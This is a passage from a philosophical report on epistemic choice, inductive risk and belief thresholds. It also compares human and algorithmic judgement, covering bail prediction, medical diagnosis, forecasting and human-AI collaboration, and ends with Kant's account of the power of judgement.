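In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James argued that people have a choice in what they believe because gaining truth and avoiding error are different aims. Someone who believes very little will make few mistakes but will also miss many truths. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had written that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that this rule expressed Clifford's own horror of being fooled, and that no amount of evidence about a question determines how much we should mind being wrong about it. He defended believing without sufficient evidence only on questions that matter, that we cannot avoid and that our intellect cannot settle. He thought that scientists could usually wait for more evidence.

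James also had in mind cases where a belief helps make itself true. Helms, in *On What We Should Believe*, describes a runner who will win a race if and only if she believes that she will. She has no evidence that she will win until she forms the belief, and then she has very good evidence. Helms concludes that we cannot believe at will, except perhaps in strange cases of this kind.

Roeber's examples are more ordinary. Suppose you are crossing a meadow and see something brownish in a distant tree. Your daughter says it is a bird and your son says it is a plastic bag. At first you should suspend belief. When you walk closer and the thing flies away, you should believe your daughter. If the evidence improves slowly enough along the way, there should be a point at which it supports belief and suspension equally well. On the view Roeber favours, either would then be rational. Jackson finds this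 plausible but thinks such moments are rare, because a few more steps will usually make the evidence favour one over the other.

Richard Pettigrew has developed James's idea into a theory of epistemic risk. Jackson compares it to choosing a restaurant. One person wants to try somewhere new and another prefers the usual place, and both may be rational. Believing is like trying the new restaurant, because it might turn out well or badly, while suspending belief is the safe option. Jackson is unsure whether Pettigrew means the theory to apply to one person at one time or only to differences between people. Zach Quanbeck and Alex Worsnip do apply it to one person, who they think may sometimes choose between boldly believing and cautiously suspending belief.

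Neither Roeber's cases nor Pettigrew's theory lets a person choose between believing a claim and believing the opposite. The runner may have that choice, because if she believed that she would lose, she would be right about that too. Jackson points out that few beliefs supply enough evidence for themselves in this way, but she thinks people often have the same choice in ordinary life. In one of her cases, you are deciding whether to invest a large sum in a new company. It is growing fast, its founders are strong and several experienced investors have put money in. But its market is crowded, it makes no profit, and some of its growth figures may be inflated. One adviser you trust calls it a rare opportunity, and another calls it a typical failure driven by hype. Jackson holds that you could rationally believe that the company will succeed, believe that it will fail, or suspend belief. If the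 company then signs a major contract and its early revenue beats expectations, believing that it will fail may stop being rational, but you could still rationally believe that it will succeed or suspend belief.

She contrasts this with a fair coin toss, where the reasons to expect heads and tails match exactly and everyone agrees that you should suspend belief. The evidence about the company is of different kinds, such as revenue figures and an adviser's hunch, and she doubts that these always combine into one precise probability.

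Roger White argued against all such options in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). If the evidence permits you to believe either that the company will succeed or that it will fail, you might as well take a pill that gives you one of the two beliefs at random, since you would end up with a permitted belief without the trouble of thinking. Yet it seems absurd to form a belief this way, and once you knew that a pill had produced your belief, you would have little reason to trust it.

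White's objection is much stronger against a choice between believing and disbelieving than against a choice between believing and suspending belief. An investor who picks at random between expecting success and expecting failure will be right about half the time, whatever companies she looks at. But if she considers only claims that are 70% likely to be true, and tosses a coin to decide whether to believe each one or suspend belief, about 70% of her beliefs will be true. She will have fewer beliefs than if she had believed every claim, but they will be just as reliable. So the objection is weaker against Roeber's and Pettigrew's cases than against Jackson's company example.

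Jackson leaves her full answer to a later chapter, but she argues that if we had to suspend belief whenever the evidence was complicated, we would have to suspend it on many everyday and theoretical questions. That may not be much of a hardship. For example, an investor who suspends belief can still think that success is fairly likely and invest a small amount.

### Which mistake to risk

The amount of evidence we need to accept a claim may depend on what happens if we are wrong. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists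 have to make value judgements as part of doing science.

The same idea can be put in numbers. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 and 1. Say that someone has credence *c* in a claim, that a true belief is worth *R* to her, that a false belief costs her *W*, and that suspending belief is worth 0. The expected value of believing the claim is:

*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*

Believing is better than suspending when this is more than 0. That happens when *cR* is greater than (1 − *c*)*W*, or, rearranging, when:

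*c* > *W*/(*R* + *W*)

Kenny Easwaran derived a threshold of this kind in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016). In it, *R* measures how much someone cares about gaining truth and *W* how much she cares about avoiding error, which are James's two aims.

Two doctors might look at the same scans and biopsy and both have credence 0.7 that the tumour is aggressive. Both value a true belief at 1. The first thinks a false belief would be three times as bad as a true one would be good, so her *W* is 3. The second sets *W* at 1.

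- First doctor: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so she suspends belief. Her threshold is 3/4, or 0.75.
- Second doctor: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so he believes that the tumour is aggressive. His threshold is 1/2, or 0.5.

The two doctors agree about how likely it is that the tumour is aggressive but disagree about how bad it would be to be wrong, and neither has misread the evidence. If the first doctor's credence rose to exactly 0.75, believing and suspending belief would both score 0, and she would be at the balance point that Roeber describes. Unless his credence is exactly 0.5, the second doctor does better by believing the more likely answer than by suspending belief.

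The values the doctors assign to outcomes also affect what they should investigate. Suppose another biopsy would settle the question, giving each doctor a true belief, worth 1, whatever the result. The first doctor would gain 1, because suspending belief is worth 0 to her. The second would gain only 0.6, because his present belief has an expected value of 0.4. If both count a two-week delay as a loss of 0.8, the first should order the biopsy and the second should not.

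Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey may need different degrees of assurance, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis will suit both. If the scientist gives them the probability, each can apply a suitable standard.

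Jeffrey's advice would work well for the two doctors. Either could tell the patient that there is a 70% chance that the tumour is aggressive, and let her say how much she minds each kind of mistake. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. Jeffrey answered that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about what one's credence ought to be. For example, someone can be 70% confident that it will rain without having accepted any claim that 70% is the right credence.

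But someone has to produce the number, and this may already involve deciding which mistakes to risk. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discusses a study in which researchers fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. Some slides were borderline, and counting one as a tumour risks overstating the danger of dioxin, while leaving it out risks understating it. People make many small decisions like this before a scientist can report a probability, so Jeffrey's reply removes the value judgement from the last step but not from all the earlier ones.

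The threshold is also too simple as a theory of belief. Suppose the first doctor has credence 0.8 that the tumour is aggressive and, independently, credence 0.8 that the patient's heart could stand an operation. Each credence is above 0.75, so she should believe each claim. But her credence that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so she should suspend belief about the two together, which is odd if she believes each of them. Brian Weatherson goes further in *Rationality*, arguing that someone can rationally have credence 1 in a claim without believing it. If he is right, no threshold could determine what people believe. The doctors can still use the arithmetic to work out when a claim is worth relying on, given what they stand to gain or lose, and this is the part a machine can copy.

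### Machines that decline to answer

Engineers have long built systems that can decline to answer. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a machine that reads printed characters and may reject any too smudged to identify. His rule minimised the expected penalty for the machine's decisions, using penalties that somebody had assigned in advance.

The same calculation applies to large language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This sets both *W* and the threshold at 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, and deducting enough points for mistakes that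 answering is worthwhile only above that level. For a level of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, the same as the first doctor's *W*.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy is an empirical question. But machines can clearly suspend belief too, or at least behave as if they do, when the evidence is too weak. They can also use the second calculation and ask for another test when the result would be worth the delay.

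Chow's machine did not choose *W*, the measure of how bad a misread character would be. A bank might set *W* high because a misread digit could send money to the wrong account, while a library scanning old novels might set it low. People also often get their own *W* from elsewhere. A doctor's caution may come from her teachers, her hospital's rules, fear of a lawsuit or a temperament she never chose. She can reconsider it, perhaps after seeing what a false alarm did to a patient. Developers can also let a system adjust its *W* in response to complaints, but they choose which complaints it learns from, much as the doctor's teachers chose which cases to show her.

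If *R*, *W* and the credence are all fixed, calculative reasoning determines what to believe, and a choice remains only when the credence falls exactly on the threshold. In cases like that of the two doctors, then, epistemic choice is a choice about how much to care about each kind of mistake. That makes it part of the ability to choose values rather than a separate human capacity.

Jackson's company may be an exception. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of credences in its success, from 0.2 to 0.85 (the numbers are invented). An investor with a threshold of 0.75 could take 0.85 as her credence and believe that the company will succeed. She could take 0.5 and suspend belief. Or she could take 0.2, which makes failure 80% likely, and believe that it will fail. Her values are the same in all three cases, so she would be choosing what to believe without choosing her values. But White's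 objection is also strongest here, because neither the evidence nor anything she cares about favours one number over another. A program could also pick a number from the range, and it is hard to see why her choice would be better than the program's.

### Whose belief it is

Someone who thinks human judgement is different could accept all this and reply that a system which declines to answer still has no belief of its own to suspend. Hieronymi's account of belief helps explain what such a system would lack. She says that believing something means taking it to be true in a way that makes you answerable to certain questions. If I believe that the butler did it, you can ask me what shows that he did, and why I still trust him with my valuables. I don't owe you the same answers if I am only supposing it for the sake of argument.

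A language model will answer both questions fluently, so someone who denies that it is answering for a belief must identify something the model lacks. One candidate is the taking condition, the claim that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. Human judgement would then differ from machine judgement because people reason for reasons, and this could be true even if nobody ever chose a belief.

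Williams also imagined a machine without beliefs. According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1*, it has states that can be true or false, that are based on evidence and that it expresses in assertions. But it has no will, so it cannot choose to say something insincere. Williams thought that we would credit it with a sort of primitive knowledge but not with beliefs. Surprisingly, this makes the ability to lie part of what separates a believer from an instrument. Williams denied that people choose their beliefs, and the example does not suggest that they do, because on his view the will that the machine lacks is needed for choosing what to say.

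Salmieri and Bayer's account of what makes a belief one's own does involve choice. They imagine four people who believe that low-carbohydrate diets are a healthy way to lose weight quickly. One heard it from a colleague, one has seen friends lose weight, one is a nutritionist who has read the research, and one carried out some of that research. In one sense they all believe the same thing, but they will respond differently when a new study casts doubt on it. In Salmieri and Bayer's view, holding a belief consists partly in what a person goes on doing with it, such as drawing conclusions from it, looking for evidence against it, or deliberately avoiding that evidence. In a note, they add that a belief is not fully a person's own until the person has used some method to integrate it with their other beliefs.

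By that standard, ownership of a belief comes in degrees, and a person who repeats what a colleague said has little of it. A language model that keeps no record of a conversation does nothing to maintain a claim after the conversation ends. But developers can give a system a memory and have it check new claims against old ones, and it might then do more to maintain its beliefs than the person repeating a colleague does. If such a system still would not own its beliefs, the reason must be something other than a failure to maintain them.

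People can also lose some of their control over what they believe. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, considers a woman called Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior. She later learns that science does not support this. She can in principle change her mind, but this may be hard if social media show her only people who agree with her, or if a system gives her statistics linking skin colour to success without any information about causes. Coeckelbergh claims only that her surroundings make her freedom harder to use, not that she has lost it. He mentions doubts about whether AI systems have any such control, including the argument that they lack human understanding, but leaves the question open.

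Claire did not choose her upbringing, so she did not choose the racist belief it gave her. Helms thinks people are responsible for their beliefs only through earlier choices that shaped those beliefs, such as what they read and whom they listened to. He accepts that this often makes it very difficult to tell how far someone is to blame. We may hesitate to blame Claire for what she believed as a child, but we have much better grounds for blaming her if she sees evidence against her belief and avoids thinking about it because it makes her uncomfortable. When a language model repeats the same racist claim, people usually complain to the company that trained it.

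## Whether machines are better at finding out what is true

Premise 3 is that machines are, or will be, better than people at working out what is true. Social scientists began testing a version of this claim before electronic computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. For each person he took 21 facts, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

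### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of this kind. He distinguished the information someone has from the way they combine it. Experts combine it clinically, by thinking it over and perhaps discussing it with colleagues. The mechanical method is to apply a formula, so the same facts always give the same prediction. In this report's terms, using a formula is epistemic reasoning by calculation.

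The facts a formula uses can be quite subjective. One formula for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy included psychiatrists' opinions about whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Among patients who went into remission, the formula's predictions were right 90% of the time and the psychiatrists' 52%.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that formulas did at least as well as the experts in every study in Meehl's book. They also describe a larger review of 136 studies covering predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnoses to bankruptcies. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Formulas won in 64 studies,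 experts won in 8, and 64 were ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full version of the review, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

The experts often had more information than the formula, and never less. In a 1943 study, counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of new college students. The equation used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had these plus personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview, yet they predicted women's grades only as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. Across the 136 studies, neither training nor experience made much difference to how experts compared with formulas.

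Grove and Meehl think ties should count in favour of formulas, which usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That is a good reason to use the formula, but premise 3 is about accuracy, and a cheaper formula that is only as accurate as an expert is no better at finding out the truth. The review gives strong evidence that experts rarely beat formulas at these tasks, but weaker evidence that formulas beat experts, since formulas clearly did so in just under half of the studies.

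### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 0.84 probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. We then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, so together they might affect a lot of cases.

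Experts often appeal to this example when they overrule a formula. Grove and Meehl reply that an expert and a formula are right equally often when they agree. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and in the studies they are not. The professor's broken leg is also an unusually clear case, because anybody can see the cast and everybody knows that it makes walking harder. A parole board that thinks it has noticed a change in a prisoner's attitude may be wrong about the change, or about whether it makes another crime less likely.

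Grove and Meehl acknowledge that an expert's good reasons for disagreeing could be hidden among bad ones. Suppose that a formula answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. A clinician disagrees with it in 20 cases. In five of these she has noticed something like a broken leg, and she is right about four. In the other 15 she has only weighed the same facts differently, and she is right about four of those too. She has then corrected eight of the formula's mistakes and added 12 of her own, for a total of 66. If she had disagreed only about the five broken legs, she would have scored 73, better than the formula and much better than she did by trusting herself throughout. (The numbers are invented.)

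In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether experts could do this. Economists studying bail have since come close to such a test.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

American judges decide whether an arrested person should wait for trial in jail or at home, based largely on a prediction of what the person would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make this prediction from the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

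It is hard to tell whether such an algorithm does better than the judges, because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have come back to court if released. The jailed defendants may also differ from released ones with similar records, since the judge may have seen something in court that the records leave out.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers know whether each of the lenient judge's 90 appeared in court. The algorithm can choose ten of them to jail, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 failed to appear, it chose better than the strict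 judge did.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from simulations that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. A judge might also care about preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly, and they report that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They think a large part of the judges' problem was treating noise as information.

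In that comparison, the algorithm and the judges worked separately. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for releasing more people. On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

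But one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. These judges disagreed with it about as often as the others did, and about defendants with similar records. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

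So some people can recognise broken legs, though most of these judges could not. The better judges were not more experienced and did not differ in their politics, so a court would have had trouble identifying them without measuring their results. They may also have done better than the algorithm because they had more information, not because they reasoned better. If each defendant's mental health and finances were added to the algorithm's data, their advantage might disappear, though for now a person would usually have to find out those facts.

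These studies measured arrests, but a judge might want to know who will commit a crime. Someone can commit a crime without being arrested, and the chance of arrest depends partly on where the police patrol. An algorithm that predicts arrests better than a judge does may not be better at predicting crimes.

### Language models, doctors and forecasters

Large language models can combine facts that nobody has put into a fixed list, such as those in a doctor's notes. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description of the patient, and the doctor or system had to ask questions and order examinations before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which used a language model to simulate several doctors working together, was right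 about 80% of the time, while practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on a subset of the cases.

The gap is enormous, but the doctors were not allowed to search the internet, consult books or ask colleagues. They were generalists, and the journal had selected the cases because they were unusual. A family doctor spends more time working out which of many ordinary headaches need attention than diagnosing unusual cases, and this test included no healthy patients.

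In part of *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used more ordinary cases, giving the records of fewer than 80 real emergency patients to OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors. Using only what the hospital knew when each patient arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or something very close, in about two-thirds of cases. The doctors did so in roughly half. This is better evidence about hospital work, but the model and the doctors were all reading notes that somebody else had made after seeing the patient.

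Models do much worse when they have to get the facts from an untrained person. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 35% of the time, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details and sometimes did not accept a correct suggestion. A good doctor knows what to ask when a patient leaves something out, so a test that supplies all the facts omits part of diagnosis.

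Forecasting allows a cleaner test, because nobody can have read the answer before it exists. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

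*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continually updated test of forecasting on matters such as economic statistics, conflicts and elections. It compared models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. On the questions all three groups answered, superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122, where lower is better. By October 2025, after the organisers adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The organisers projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

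The superforecasters' lead is evidence against premise 3 as a claim about today's machines, but it is little evidence against the claim that machines *will* be better. Which people to compare with machines also depends on who is using the model. A government that can hire superforecasters should not conclude much from a model's ability to match the public. That ability is more relevant to most people who ask a model about next year's inflation, because they cannot consult a superforecaster.

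### People and machines together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that had measured people alone, machines alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding the machine tended to help where people were better than the machine, but adding a person tended to make the results worse where the machine was better.

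This is much like what happened with the bail judges. To improve on a more accurate machine, a person has to know when it is wrong, and people who are less accurate than the machine are often bad at this. The experiments in the review date from before mid-2023, so few of them involved the language models people now use. But Goh, Gallo and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

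DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found a similar problem in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. A model that correctly identified false headlines did not necessarily help readers tell true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, readers became less likely to believe the headline.

Some newer trials are more encouraging. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked the patient's record for possible errors as they filled it in and interrupted them only when it detected one. Reviewers judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The researchers did not find a clear difference in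 how patients fared. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study.

A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

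Both arrangements give the machine a limited job instead of asking a person to weigh its opinion every time, which may be why they worked. The trials show that machines can help people find things out. But neither trial included a group whose cases the machine handled alone, so they don't show whether the people improved on what the machine could do by itself.

### The same answer by a different route

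*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* objects to settling the matter by scores. It argues that people and language models can produce the same answer through processes so different that only one of them counts as judging. It divides human judgement into seven stages and finds a "fault line" at each:

- People start from what they see, hear and learn from others, while a model starts from text.
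- They interpret a situation, while a model splits text into pieces.
- They draw on memories and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds, while a model has associations between words.
- They have emotions and goals, which a model lacks.
- They reason about causes, while a model relies on correlations.
- They notice when they are unsure and can hold back, while a model must produce an answer.
- Their judgements express values and carry consequences for them, while a model only predicts words.

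Several of these claims are too strong. Models can decline to answer, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their work on guessing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mechanism that makes one of its models decline questions by default. Another mechanism switches it off when the model recognises the subject. This system is more than a habit of writing "I'm not sure", but it is crude, and the model may invent an answer when the recognition goes wrong.

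The claim about associations between words also has a small counterexample. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could then work out the positions of the pieces from activity inside the network. When they altered that activity, the network predicted moves that fit the altered position. A board game is far simpler than a hospital or an election, but the example shows that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can represent what the sequence is about.

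The direct evidence for the paper's view is an experiment on news sources. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets against published standards. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets, but two of them also rated about a third of the reliable ones unreliable. All six were more likely to make this mistake if the outlet leaned to the right. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often occur together in their training text.

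The researchers also gave the models only the outlets' web addresses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with NewsGuard, Google's Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models may therefore have relied largely on what they had already learned about each outlet. But people who trust the BBC don't usually inspect its homepage first either, and an outlet's reputation is evidence of how reliable it is.

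Loru and colleagues also asked 50 people without special training to rate Italian outlets, following the same steps as a system built on Gemini. The people read the pages and chose which criteria mattered most, but their ratings showed little or no agreement with NewsGuard's. Gemini identified all the unreliable outlets but also rated many reliable ones unreliable. The people gave more weight than Gemini did to tone and professional writing, and less to whether a site revealed who owned it.

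### When the process matters

If a machine and a person were equally accurate in every possible case, neither would be better at finding out what is true, however differently they reached their answers. But no test covers every case, so knowing how a system gets its answers can help us predict where it will fail, even if its score so far is excellent.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes several models that researchers had trained to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that having asthma *lowered* the risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died for lack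 of that care. More test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, but a doctor who read the rule could see it at once.

The news models' treatment of right-leaning outlets is a milder case of the same problem. Political language often accompanies unreliability, so it can serve as a proxy for it, but the proxy fails for a careful conservative newspaper, which uses political language and is still reliable. People use proxies too, such as good grammar for accuracy, and a scam with good grammar can fool them.

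Models can also do worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that understood why the original answer was right should have chosen this option. Every model's accuracy fell, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. It fell least for DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering. The result is evidence that some models relied on familiar patterns. It is weaker evidence that people do not, because the researchers did not test doctors, who might also have found the new version harder.

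Misplaced confidence is harder for users to detect in a model than in most people. *Epistemological Fault Lines* notes that people treat fluent, confident speech as a sign of knowledge. In one mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible. Relying on fluency is reasonable with people, who often hesitate when they know little about a subject, but a language model can write as smoothly about a disease it has made up as about measles.

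The paper also uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces the work of evaluating evidence, and claims that this condition persists even when the answers are accurate. The harm it describes is that users receive a finished answer and stop judging for themselves. That may well be a harm, but it would not make the machine worse at finding out what is true. People also accept finished answers from doctors and encyclopedias. A defender of the paper could reply that somebody evaluated the evidence behind those answers. But for a user who only wants a true answer, a long record of being right is a good substitute for that evaluation, as it was in the case of Moor's successful bettor.

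The paper also calls for tests of whether models express uncertainty properly, cope when familiar correlations break down, and decline to answer when they should. Such tests would be useful, but it is less clear what the paper could conclude from them. It says that Epistemia comes from the way models are built and would remain even if their behaviour were accurate and their confidence matched their accuracy. On that view, a model that passed every test would still have Epistemia, so we could use the tests to decide how far to rely on a model, but not whether it judges.

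### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is safest for predictions that people make repeatedly from similar records, such as who will miss a court date. Formulas and algorithms have been at least as accurate as most experts at these predictions for decades. In diagnosis, the evidence supports the premise for cases that someone has already written up, but not yet for a frightened patient who forgets to mention a symptom. In forecasting, models were more accurate than the public by late 2025, but not more accurate than the best human forecasters. In the experiment on rating news sources, models beat untrained people but could not have beaten the professionals, because the professionals' ratings were the standard. In mathematics, people or programs can check a machine's proof, so a machine's success is easier to establish there than in the other fields.

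Many questions never get a reliable answer, so neither human nor machine judgements about them can be scored. Historians may never learn why a minister changed sides, for example, or a family whether a different treatment would have saved someone. For such questions, premise 3 is a guess based on how machines do on questions whose answers can be checked.

Even where machines are better at combining evidence, people often still gather it. For example, a nurse notices that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, or a judge finds out that a defendant has nowhere to sleep. Unless machines can also collect such facts, some of the value of involving people lies in epistemic reasoning, because they help find out what is true. In that case, the argument that all of the value lies in "something further" is wrong.

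## Judgement as applying rules to particular cases

Once the facts of a case are known, somebody still has to decide which rules apply to them. Suppose a hospital refuses liver transplants to patients who are "unlikely to stop drinking". A nurse who finds out exactly how much a patient drinks still has to decide whether he is unlikely to stop. Immanuel Kant thought that such decisions take a separate ability, the power of judgement, which no number of rules could replace. If he was right, and if machines can only follow rules, this ability could fill the blank in premise 1.

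### Kant's regress

Kant gave the argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In football, for example, a player commits an offence if the ball touches her arm when the arm has made her body "unnaturally bigger". Suppose a defender jumps for a header with her arms out, and the ball hits her elbow.

1. The referee knows the rule but has to decide whether this arm has made this body unnaturally bigger.
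2. A second rule can help with applying the first. Football has one: an arm position is unnatural if the player's movement neither causes nor justifies it.
3. The referee must now decide whether the jump justified this position. A third rule could explain how to tell, but it would also use general words, and the referee would have to decide whether they fit this jump.
4. If applying a rule always meant following another rule, the referee would never finish, and nobody could apply any rule.
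5. Referees do apply rules. So at some point they apply one without following another.

Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, through lack of talent or practice on real cases. He compared examples to a toddler's walking frame.

The argument shows that applying rules depends on some ability other than following rules, but not what that ability is or that no mechanism could have it. Computers also have to avoid the regress, and they do so without any talent. Anything that follows one of Turing's tables must recognise a 1. An electronic computer does this with a circuit that responds to a voltage, without a further rule for recognising 1s.

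This is easy only because engineers make 1s and 0s hard to confuse. Most concepts in real rules are more like "unnaturally bigger". MYCIN's advice on antibiotics could depend on whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection, and the physician supplied the answer when prompted. So before the program applied its rules, a person had already decided whether the patient fell under the concept, which is the step Kant was writing about.

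The referee has a rule and must decide whether a case falls under it. Kant called this determining judgement in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In reflecting judgement, someone has only the case and must look for a rule or concept to fit it. In June 1981, for instance, doctors in Los Angeles reported that five previously healthy young men had caught a kind of pneumonia that normally attacks people with badly weakened immune systems. No known disease fitted the cases, so the doctors and others had to work out what the cases had in common. The name AIDS came only the following year. Kant's own examples include judgements of beauty, since people who call a rose beautiful expect others to agree but cannot point to a rule that makes it so.

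### What Aristotle, Wittgenstein and Dreyfus add

Aristotle wrote about a similar ability, *phronesis* or practical wisdom, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A person with practical wisdom has learned to see what a particular situation requires. Aristotle observed that young people can be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, and it takes years to become familiar with enough of them.

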